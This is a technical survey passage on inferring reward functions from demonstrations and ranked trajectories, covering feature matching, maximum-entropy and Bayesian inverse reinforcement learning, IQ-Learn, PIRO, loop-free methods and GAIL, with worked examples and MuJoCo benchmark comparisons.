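# Learning reward functions from demonstrations and ranked trajectories

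## Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. The reward function that computes it defines the task, for example by adding points for moving forward and subtracting points for falling over. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write this function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would account for recorded behaviour. A related group of methods takes recordings of uneven quality, ranked from worst to best, and infers a reward function that agrees with the ranking.

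Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to show why it is hard to specify a reward function by hand. A driver trades off following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed and choice of lane, and a reward function needs a numerical weight for each. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could specify these weights with confidence. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

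### The ordinary problem, with an example

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Running a policy produces a trajectory (also called a rollout), a recorded sequence of states, with or without the actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t so that later rewards count for less.

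A robot starts in room A, and at each step it can stay where it is or cross between rooms A and B. Every step in B earns one point, a step in A earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. If the robot crosses to B and stays there, its return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If it crosses at every step, it is in B only half the time and its return is about 4.74.

The same expected returns can be calculated from a policy's occupancy measure, which counts how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighting a visit at step t by γ^t. For "cross, then stay", the counts are 1 for crossing from A and 9 for staying in B. For constant crossing, they are about 5.26 for crossing from A and 4.74 for crossing from B. Multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action, then adding the products, gives the expected return. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) also relies on the one-to-one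 correspondence between policies and occupancy measures, which means that finding the best policy amounts to finding the best achievable set of counts.

### Turning the problem round

Suppose the reward is unknown and we have only a recording of the states visited: A, B, B, B, and so on. A reward for being in B would explain the recording, but so would a penalty for being in A, or a reward of zero everywhere, since every behaviour is then optimal.

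*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998), a three-page extended abstract for a conference on learning theory, posed the problem of recovering the reward from behaviour. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), one use Russell had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, where the reward is hard to specify. Economists had worked on related problems for some time. Russell cites Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on estimating firms' demand for labour and a 1994 paper by John Rust on whether people follow Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule behind most methods for solving Markov decision processes.

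Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, precisely defined the problem as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They worked out the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then derived three algorithms. Two of these need the complete policy, and the third needs only a finite set of trajectories. Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, they also needed a rule for choosing among them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this rule as maximum margin, which prefers a reward under which the demonstrator's return exceeds that of any alternative policy by a margin.

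### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the right reward. They assumed that a designer can list features of a state, each a number between 0 and 1, such as "in the right lane" or "has just hit another car". They also assumed that the true reward, meaning the one the demonstrator is pursuing, is a weighted sum of those features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with the weights w unknown. For any policy π, let μ(π) be the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. These totals are the policy's feature counts (Abbeel and Ng's term is "feature expectations"). Two lines then show why it is enough to match the expert's counts:

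expected return of π = w·μ(π)

|return of learner − return of expert| = |w·(μ_learner − μ_expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_learner − μ_expert‖ ≤ ε

The second line holds for every weight vector of length at most 1, provided the learner's counts are within ε of the expert's. The learner therefore does as well as the expert, to within ε, under whatever linear reward the expert had in mind, without having to identify that reward. If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, the loss grows only in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation.

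To match the expert's counts, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below ε. A person can then pick a policy by inspection, or the program can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average counts close to the expert's. With this mixture, the averages can match even if no single run resembles anything the expert did. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states, so a larger environment doesn't require more demonstrations if the number of features stays the same.

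Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator with a car that moved faster than all the surrounding traffic. One of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including "nice" (avoid collisions) and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced every style. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. These signs fit the styles, although there is no theoretical guarantee about individual weights. Some counts matched less closely. For the nasty style, the middle-lane count was 0.47 for the demonstrator and 0.32 for the learner. Nobody had specified a true reward for these styles, so the learned policies could not be scored against one.

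### Why want a reward and not only a policy

If a good policy can come from a possibly wrong reward, inferring a reward may be unnecessary. Behavioural cloning instead uses supervised learning to copy the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. It treats each state-action pair as a training example and adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. It needs no reward and no practice in the environment. Its known weakness is compounding error. A small mistake takes the agent to a state that the recordings barely cover, where the next mistake is more likely and takes it further from the demonstrations.

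Abbeel and Ng wrote that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes the reward function to be "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This is an assumption, but one of their experiments is relevant to whether the reward function is succinct. They used a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried a reward. A learner that fitted 64 weights, one for each block, approached the expert's performance with far fewer trajectories than methods that copied actions, because copying requires an action for each of the 16,384 cells. The comparison somewhat favours the reward learner, which also had a full model of how the grid worked and an exact solver.

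Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. This holds for the true reward, but experiments are needed to determine whether it holds for an inferred one.

There are two more reasons to infer a reward rather than only copy the behaviour. First, anyone studying people or animals wants to know the reward itself, and a policy that reproduces the behaviour would not reveal it. Second, a clumsy demonstrator may be pursuing a sensible goal. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) argues that an agent which works out that goal ought in principle to do better than the demonstrator. Extrapolation here means correctly predicting that behaviour better than any in the data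 deserves a higher return.

### What counts as data

The most informative recordings contain both states and actions, and ordinary behavioural cloning needs the actions. A video of someone else's robot shows the robot's movements but not its motor commands. Some methods can learn without the actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018), for instance, compares transitions from one state to the next.

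Ranked trajectories can also lack actions, since T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), the method of Brown, Goo and colleagues, needs only states and a ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) clone the demonstrator, add increasing amounts of randomness to the clone's actions and rank the noisier rollouts lower. Their method, D-REX, therefore assumes that more noise means worse performance, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may fail in more complex domains. A recording of an agent in training can also yield a ranking if one assumes that later attempts are better than earlier ones.

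The experimenter can also sort the trajectories by a known score, but the ranking then depends on the true reward. In the main T-REX experiments on simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the benchmark's own reward, saved its policy at regular intervals, recorded a trajectory from each saved policy and ranked the trajectories by their true returns. No expert ranked these trajectories, although *Imitating the Imperfect* describes T-REX as relying on experts for its comparisons. The reward network received only the order, which carries much less information than the scores but contained no errors. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues ranked the trajectories by when the agent produced them. Even this ranking depended on the true reward, because the agent had been learning to maximise it.

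A human preference label is a person's judgement that one trajectory is better than another, and it can be wrong. When Brown and colleagues collected such labels for Atari games from paid online workers, the resulting rankings agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs.

### The simulated robots

Many of the comparisons between these methods use locomotion tasks in the physics engine MuJoCo ("Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact"). The *MuJoCo* overview in the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, lists eleven tasks, five of which matter most here. *Hopper* is a torso on a single leg, and *Walker2D* adds a second leg. *Half Cheetah* is a two-dimensional runner with one front and one back leg. *Ant*, which has four legs, and *Humanoid*, which has two legs and two arms, move in three dimensions.

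At each step the agent receives a list of numbers, mainly the positions and velocities of the body parts, and returns a torque for each motor. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and in most tasks ends early if the robot falls. The true reward at each step is forward speed, plus a fixed bonus for staying upright, minus a control cost proportional to the sum of the squared torques. Ant and Humanoid also subtract a small cost for hard contact with the ground. In the current version of each task the details are these:

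| Task | Observations | Torques | What ends an episode early | Upright bonus per step | Weight of control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | torso below 0.7 m or tilted by 0.2 radians | 1 | 0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | nothing | none | 0.1 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m or tilt of 1 radian | 1 | 0.001 |
| Ant | 105 | 8 | torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m | 1 | 0.5 |
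| Humanoid | 348 | 17 | torso height outside 1.0–2.0 m | 5 | 0.1 |

The bonus makes raw scores easy to misread. A Humanoid that stays on its feet for a full episode collects 5,000 points from the bonus alone, even if it never moves forward, and a Hopper collects 1,000. Early termination also matters, because when a fall ends the episode, any learned reward that is positive at every step favours staying upright, even if it carries no information about running.

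These tasks are also easier for reward learning than they look. The observations omit the robot's distance travelled but include its forward velocity, so a reward network can recover most of the true reward from a single input. In the T-REX experiments, the agent received the benchmark's control cost on top of the learned reward, so the network did not have to learn that term. Brown and colleagues checked that the control cost alone did not produce forward movement, and they evaluated the learned policies by distance travelled rather than return.

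Scores from different years may not be comparable because the test environments have changed. Version 5 of Walker2d gave both feet the same friction, whereas in versions 2 to 4 one foot was more slippery than the other. The observations in version 5 of Ant include 78 contact-force values that version 4 left out by default.

### Four positions

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is nearly optimal but somewhat random, and looks for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Adversarial imitation trains a policy to match the demonstrator's behaviour. It is based on a result in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) that inverse reinforcement learning can be seen as a procedure for producing a policy with the expert's occupancy measure. Ranking methods such as T-REX and D-REX do not assume that the demonstrator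 is good, and look for a reward that explains why some trajectories rank above others. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions without learning a reward.

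## Treating the demonstrator as nearly optimal: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, share the demonstrator's feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer one of them. Real demonstrators also make mistakes, so the recorded behaviour may not be optimal under any reward except trivial ones, such as zero everywhere. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) dealt with both difficulties by assuming that the demonstrator can take any route, with a probability that grows exponentially with the route's return.

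The model's main advantage is that it assigns a probability to every trajectory. A wrong turn therefore makes a candidate reward less likely without ruling it out. This matters because people often deviate from the optimum in complex tasks, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers can also use the probabilities to compare rival models on held-out trajectories, or combine the model with others, for instance to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. The reward also has a definite meaning, because the difference in return between two routes is the log odds that the demonstrator takes one rather than the other.

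### Deriving the model

Suppose that every action has a certain outcome. A path ζ then has feature counts f(ζ), and its return is θ·f(ζ) for some unknown weights θ. Let f̃ be the average counts in the demonstrations. Among all probability distributions over paths that reproduce f̃ on average, Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. It expresses no preference between paths beyond what the counts require:

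maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

To solve this, attach a multiplier θ to the first constraint and λ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. This gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ))

The multipliers are the reward weights, and the exponential form follows from the constraints and the choice of entropy. To find θ, maximise the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). Its gradient is

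f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts the model expects. The log-likelihood has no false peaks, so following the gradient uphill leads to the best weights. There the counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal returns applies.

Suppose two routes to work have returns of −1 and −2. Under the model, the demonstrator takes the better route with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 73%. If the demonstrator actually takes it 90% of the time, and the only feature equals 1 on the better route and 0 on the other, the gradient is 0.90 − 0.73 = 0.17. The gap between the two returns should therefore widen until the predicted odds reach 9 to 1, at a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

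The likelihood depends only on the gap between the two routes' returns, so returns of −1 and −3.2 fit exactly as well as 10 and 7.8. If the demonstrator never takes the worse route, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. In practice a penalty on large weights prevents this, and Ziebart and colleagues note that such a penalty is also the right response to uncertainty about the true feature counts.

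### When actions have random outcomes

The 2008 paper handles random outcomes with an approximation that multiplies the exponential of a path's return by the probability of the random events along it. An action's weight is then the average of the exponentiated returns that might follow it, and a few very good outcomes can dominate that average. For example, a safe action that returns 0 and a gamble that returns +2 or −2 with equal chance have the same average return, but the gamble's weight is (e² + e⁻²)/2, or 3.76, against 1 for the safe action. The model predicts that the demonstrator gambles 79% of the time. If it were fitted to a person who is indifferent between the two, it would wrongly assign the gamble a lower average return.

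Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this bias by changing which entropy the model maximises. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment, which the demonstrator doesn't choose. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the actions, each conditioned on what the demonstrator knew when acting. With discounting, the problem becomes

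maximise E[Σ γ^t (−log π(a_t|s_t))]

subject to the policy's discounted feature counts equalling the demonstrator's

and its solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), s′ is the next state, Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of s. If V(s) were the largest Q(s,a), these would be the ordinary equations for an optimal policy. The log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum, so the values are called "soft". The gradient for θ is still demonstrated counts minus expected counts. Ziebart and colleagues also proved that, among all predictors that see only what the demonstrator has seen so far, this policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens.

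In the two-room example, where each step in room B earns one point and γ is 0.9, the equations give V(A) = 12.41 and V(B) = 13.41. At every step the demonstrator ends up in B with probability 71%. V(A) is higher than 9, the best possible return from A, because V also counts entropy. Of the 12.41, about 6.4 is expected reward and 6.0 is the bonus for acting randomly.

Because V adds up all the ways to continue, the model compares whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first stretch. The soft equations give each route a probability of one third. Some other models score each action by its value assuming the demonstrator acts perfectly afterwards. They split the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The 2008 paper criticizes such models because the best policy may not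 be the most probable one.

### Evidence from taxis and a helicopter

The 2008 experiments used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Ziebart and colleagues described each road segment by features such as road type, speed and number of lanes. They fitted the feature weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 77.7% for an action-by-action model, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The improvement over the action-by-action model is statistically significant but only about one percentage point. Because the drivers' true reward is unknown, the experiments could test the model's predictions but not whether its weights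 are right.

The 2010 paper tested more directly how well the method tolerates mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues took a controller that was optimal for hovering a simulated helicopter, added noise to its actions, and recorded five short flights. They fitted a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) to these flights and computed the best controller for it. Under the original cost function, this controller always did at least as well as the noisy flights and often did better. A maximum-margin method did badly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The setting favoured the maximum-entropy method because the mistakes were random noise around an optimal controller, much as the model assumes.

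Researchers still use the maximum-entropy principle. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, applies it to large populations in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of the rest.

### Reporting uncertainty: Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum likelihood returns a single reward, however few the demonstrations. Bayesian IRL (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts with a prior probability for each reward function and multiplies it by the likelihood of the recorded actions to get a posterior distribution. A demonstrator who took the better route on 9 of 10 trips and one who took it on 90 of 100 both have a best-fitting reward gap of 2.2. But with a flat prior on the gap, the posterior's standard deviation is about 1.3 after ten trips and 0.34 after a hundred. If the demonstrations can't distinguish two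 rewards, the posterior keeps both. The posterior is hard to compute, and in 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had demonstrated the approach only in relatively simple environments, such as those with a small number of discrete states. A 2021 method called AVRIL fits an approximate posterior instead, but Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) found in *IQ-Learn* that their non-Bayesian method clearly outperformed it on three small control tasks.

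### The cost of the inner loop

Computing the gradient requires the feature counts expected under the current weights. To get them, the program solves the soft Bellman equations and then calculates how often the resulting policy visits each state. This means solving a full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the weights. This was feasible for a road map with 300,000 segments, although the 2008 experiments saved time by considering only reasonably good routes. It is harder for a robot arm, which has continuous states and whose designers may not have a model of its dynamics.

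Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from sampled trajectories instead of computing it. Their loss, written with costs c, is the average cost of the demonstrations plus

log [ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ) ]

where the sum runs over M sampled trajectories τ, and q(τ) is the probability with which the sampler produced each one. Dividing by q corrects for the sampler's habits. The estimate is poor unless the sampler often visits low-cost trajectories, and nobody knows in advance where those are. So the method alternates: it improves the policy a little under the current cost, samples from it, uses the samples to update the cost, and repeats. The cost updates now sit inside a single run of policy learning, where earlier methods ran policy learning to completion inside each cost update.

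This made it practical to use neural networks as cost functions on a real robot. Finn and colleagues gave a PR2 robot 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each of two tasks. With their method, the robot placed a plate in a rack successfully every time, while with an earlier sampling method it never did. A cost the team wrote by hand had produced a motion that cracked a plate. When pouring almonds into a cup, the robot succeeded 85% of the time with their method and 10% with the earlier one. But when they froze the learned pouring cost and trained a new policy on it for new cup positions, success fell to 34%. They concluded that for complex skills the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost.

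### Learning the soft Q-function directly

The soft Bellman equations offer another way out, because Q alone fixes the policy. It also fixes the reward, once the equation for Q is turned round:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

IQ-Learn, the method of Garg and colleagues, therefore searches over Q-functions only:

maximise E_demo[ φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first term raises the implied reward of the demonstrated actions, and the concave function φ keeps that reward from growing without limit. The second term lowers the soft value of the starting states s₀. The objective has the same structure as the log-likelihood θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), with V(s₀) in place of log Z. With discrete actions, training one network on this one objective replaces alternating between learning the reward and learning the policy. Continuous actions make the log-sum-exp too hard to compute, so a second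 network approximates the policy.

With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on Humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL, the original adversarial imitation method. On Hopper, the correlation between the implied reward and the true reward was 0.99.

Computing a reward from a trained Q-function also requires the value of the next state. In the two-room example, Q for crossing from A is 12.07. If crossing leads to B, the implied reward is 12.07 − 0.9 × 13.41 = 0, which is correct. If the door is locked and an attempt to cross leaves the robot in A, the same Q implies a reward of 12.07 − 0.9 × 12.41 = 0.9. Recovering the reward therefore requires either recorded next states or a model of the dynamics from the environment in which Q was learned. Garg and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation that prevents simple transfer to other environments.

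The practical version of IQ-Learn also differs from its theory. In theory, the objective penalises large rewards only on the demonstrator's data. On continuous control tasks this was unstable, so the implementation penalises them on the learner's data too. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what the change does. The implied reward now has a best value of

r(s,a) = (1/c) × (d_E − d_π) / (d_E + d_π)

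where d_E and d_π are how often the demonstrator and the learner take action a in state s, and c is the strength of the penalty. This always lies between −1/c and 1/c, which explains the better stability. It also weakens the claim that the reward has a meaning. Wherever the learner behaves exactly as the demonstrator does, the formula gives zero, whatever the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Like a discriminator's output in adversarial imitation, it measures the remaining difference between the two.

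LS-IQ builds on this analysis. It trains Q using a fixed reward for the demonstrator's data and a lower fixed reward for the learner's, and it limits the target values so they can't explode. It also corrects an error in how IQ-Learn treats absorbing states, which the agent can never leave, such as those after a fall. Many imitation methods implicitly give these states a reward of zero, which can push the agent towards prolonging or ending the episode, depending on the sign of its other rewards. Al-Hafez and colleagues report better performance than earlier methods, particularly in environments with absorbing states.

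### Limiting each change to the reward

Some methods keep an explicit reward network and shorten the training loop. Maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL), for example, alternates one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward, but a reward step that is too large can still make the fit worse. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, looked for a reward update that never worsens the fit.

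They start from an identity. The log-likelihood ℓ of the demonstrations equals the demonstrator's expected return under the candidate reward, minus the soft value that the best policy achieves under it. In the example of the two routes, with returns of −1 and −2, this is −1.10 − (−0.69) = −0.41, the same as 0.9 ln 0.73 + 0.1 ln 0.27. The second part is expensive, since each new reward has a new best policy. Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO) keeps the old policy in its place, which gives a surrogate ℓ_old that agrees with ℓ in value and slope at the current reward. Chen and colleagues then prove that

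ℓ(new reward) ≥ ℓ_old(new reward) − C × ε

where ε is the largest change in the reward of any state and action, and C is a constant. At the current reward, ε is zero and the two sides are equal. Any new reward that makes the right-hand side larger must therefore make the likelihood larger too. The proof assumes finitely many actions and bounded rewards, and the procedure also needs an exactly optimal policy at every step.

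C is large because it contains a term divided by (1 − γ)⁴. For the two-room problem, with rewards between −1 and 1, C is about 111,000. Changing the rewards by at most ε can raise the surrogate by no more than 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε, while the penalty is about 111,000ε. The right-hand side is therefore largest when the reward doesn't change. The same is true for any number of actions and any discount factor, because C is always greater than 2/(1 − γ). Followed exactly, the procedure never lowers the likelihood, but only because it never changes the reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and that the procedure can stall at a local maximum, but they treat the stalling as out of scope.

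Their practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable weight. The weight goes up when the last change to the reward overshot a target size and down when it undershot. PIRO also measures the change on sampled data and improves the policy only approximately, so the guarantee no longer applies and the argument for the algorithm has to come from experiments. These are the average scores over five runs on the simulated robots:

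| Task | Demonstrator | PIRO | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 3,590 | 997 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 1,848 | 508 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 | 3,023 | 4,158 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,425 | 3,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 3,826 | 1,299 |

On the easier tasks, PIRO scored close to or above the demonstrator, but ML-IRL was not far behind, which suggests that much of the performance comes from the design they share. The bonus for staying upright could account for most of the high Humanoid scores. IQ-Learn's 1,848 on that task is also hard to reconcile with the 5,227 that Garg and colleagues reported. Chen and colleagues gave all methods the same batch sizes and number of training steps, which may have suited some better than others. On harder tasks, PIRO led by a wider margin but fell well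 short of the demonstrator. At turning a pen with a simulated hand, PIRO scored 254, the next best method 44 and the demonstrator 1,063. Each PIRO iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 7 to 57 for IQ-Learn. All these scores belong to policies that trained alongside the reward, so they don't show how well the reward works by itself.

### Removing the loop

The soft Bellman equations also allow a program to recover a reward without ever training a policy by reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning gives an estimate of log π(a|s), which equals Q(s,a) − V(s). What is missing is V. If the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state, say zero for action a₀, then

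V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀]

This has only one unknown function, V, which ordinary regression can estimate. Once V is estimated, the reward of every other action follows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops this idea into GenPQR, a method that allows a broader class of assumptions than a single anchor action and has error bounds for finite data.

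The recovered reward depends heavily on the assumption about the anchor. In the two-room example, if we wrongly assume that staying put earns nothing in either room, the calculation gives a reward of +9 for crossing to B and −9 for crossing back. This reward would produce exactly the same behaviour as the true one.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Training such a policy on demonstrations gives an estimate of the slope of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. V(s) doesn't depend on the action, so Q must have the same slope. The method, LFIRL, fits a Q-function with that slope, estimates V from it, and then computes the reward. Each stage runs once, on recorded data that includes the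 demonstrations and trajectories from a simple reference policy.

Slopes don't determine the overall level of Q in each state. Adding any function b(s) to both Q and V keeps the policy the same and changes the reward by b(s) − γ b(s′). This change is potential shaping, so the added terms cancel along a trajectory. LFIRL chooses b so that the implied rewards are small and absorbing states have a value of zero. The demonstrations don't determine this convention, but leaving b out made the results worse on every task.

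Including the time to train the diffusion policy, LFIRL took 0.43 hours on a small maze and 1.87 hours on a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The fastest other method took 1.38 and 3.33 hours, and ML-IRL took 9.76 and 18.42. Across six tasks, the correlation between the learned and true rewards averaged 0.77 for LFIRL, 0.69 for ML-IRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. All three averages are well below the 0.99 reported for IQ-Learn on Hopper. LFIRL saves some time only because it outputs a reward and no policy, so anyone who wants a policy has to train one afterwards. It also needs enough demonstrations, and its performance fell when Chen and colleagues cut their number to a half and then a quarter, because the shape of Q is known in fewer places when there are fewer recorded actions.

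## Matching the demonstrator's behaviour: adversarial imitation

A policy's expected return depends only on its occupancy measure and the reward function, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function of state and action, including the demonstrator's. If the occupancy measures nearly match, the expected returns differ by at most the largest absolute reward times the sum of the absolute differences between the measures. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has a similar form but, unlike this one, requires a list of features and a true reward that is linear in them.

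In adversarial imitation, the reward is only a training device that pushes the policy towards the demonstrator's state-action counts, and it need not mean anything once the counts agree. A learner that matches these counts exactly is guaranteed the demonstrator's return but cannot exceed it, even when the demonstrator performs poorly.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to occupancy matching

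Ho and Ermon reached this position by way of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, they asked what policy results from inferring a reward with the maximum-entropy model and then training on it. They allowed any reward function of state and action, with a penalty ψ(r) to limit overfitting. Written with rewards instead of their costs, the first step is

maximise over r: E_demo[r] − max over π (E_π[r] + H(π)) − ψ(r)

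where E[r] is the expected return under r and H(π) is the policy's causal entropy. Without the penalty, this is the log-likelihood of the maximum-entropy model.

The reward and the policy pull this objective in opposite directions. Because the set of possible occupancy measures is convex and the entropy is concave, it makes no difference which of the two the program solves for first. Solving for the policy gives

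minimise over π: max over r [ Σ r(s,a) (ρ_demo(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) − ψ(r) ] − H(π)

The sum is how much the demonstrator's return exceeds the learner's under r. Maximising this sum minus the penalty ψ over all rewards gives a value that works as a distance between the two occupancy measures, and the choice of ψ determines which distance it is. Inferring a reward and then training on it therefore amounts to minimising this distance, with a bonus for entropy.

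With a constant ψ, the policy has to match the counts exactly, since a large enough reward at any mismatched state and action would make the lead arbitrarily large. The reward is then a set of Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_demo(s,a). Exact matching is impractical with a finite recording because, in a large environment, almost all the recorded counts are zero, and the policy could never visit a state that happened not to appear in the recording.

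If ψ allows only weighted sums of given features, with weights of length at most 1, the distance equals the gap in feature counts and the method is Abbeel and Ng's. This scales to large environments but fails to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour if the features leave out something important. Ho and Ermon's penalty allows any reward that is positive everywhere. The distance is then, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and is zero only when they are identical. Training a classifier provides an estimate of this divergence.

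### GAIL step by step

The resulting algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is modelled on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Here the policy produces pairs of states and actions. The discriminator outputs D(s,a), the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. (In the original paper, D is the probability that it came from the learner, so D and 1 − D trade places.) Training repeats four steps:

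1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator a little to increase E_demo[ln D] + E_π[ln(1 − D)], the usual objective for a two-class classifier.
3. Give each pair the policy visited the reward −ln(1 − D(s,a)).
4. Improve the policy a little on these rewards, using an update rule that limits how far the policy can move in one step, because the gradient estimates are noisy.

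For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_demo(s,a) / (ρ_demo(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

so D/(1 − D) is the ratio of the demonstrator's counts to the learner's. When the counts agree, D is 0.5 everywhere and no change to the policy earns more. As in guided cost learning, the updates to the reward take place inside a single run of policy learning.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, with demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. They thinned each demonstration to about 50 state-action pairs. On most of the MuJoCo tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On Humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on Reacher, a simple arm task.

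The thinning affects this comparison. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) thinned their demonstrations in the same way to make the task harder, and they note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full trajectories. They also note that GAIL can learn most MuJoCo tasks from as few as 200 recorded transitions, but may need 25 million steps in the environment to do so.

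### Three rewards from one discriminator

GAIL's formula is one of three common ways to turn the discriminator's output, D, into a reward. When D is 0.2, the learner visits a state-action pair four times as often as the demonstrator does. When D is 0.5, they visit it equally often, and when D is 0.8, the learner visits it a quarter as often.

| Reward | D = 0.2 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.8 | Divergence it minimises |
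|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 | Jensen-Shannon |
| ln D | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.22 | one without a common name |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | reverse Kullback-Leibler |

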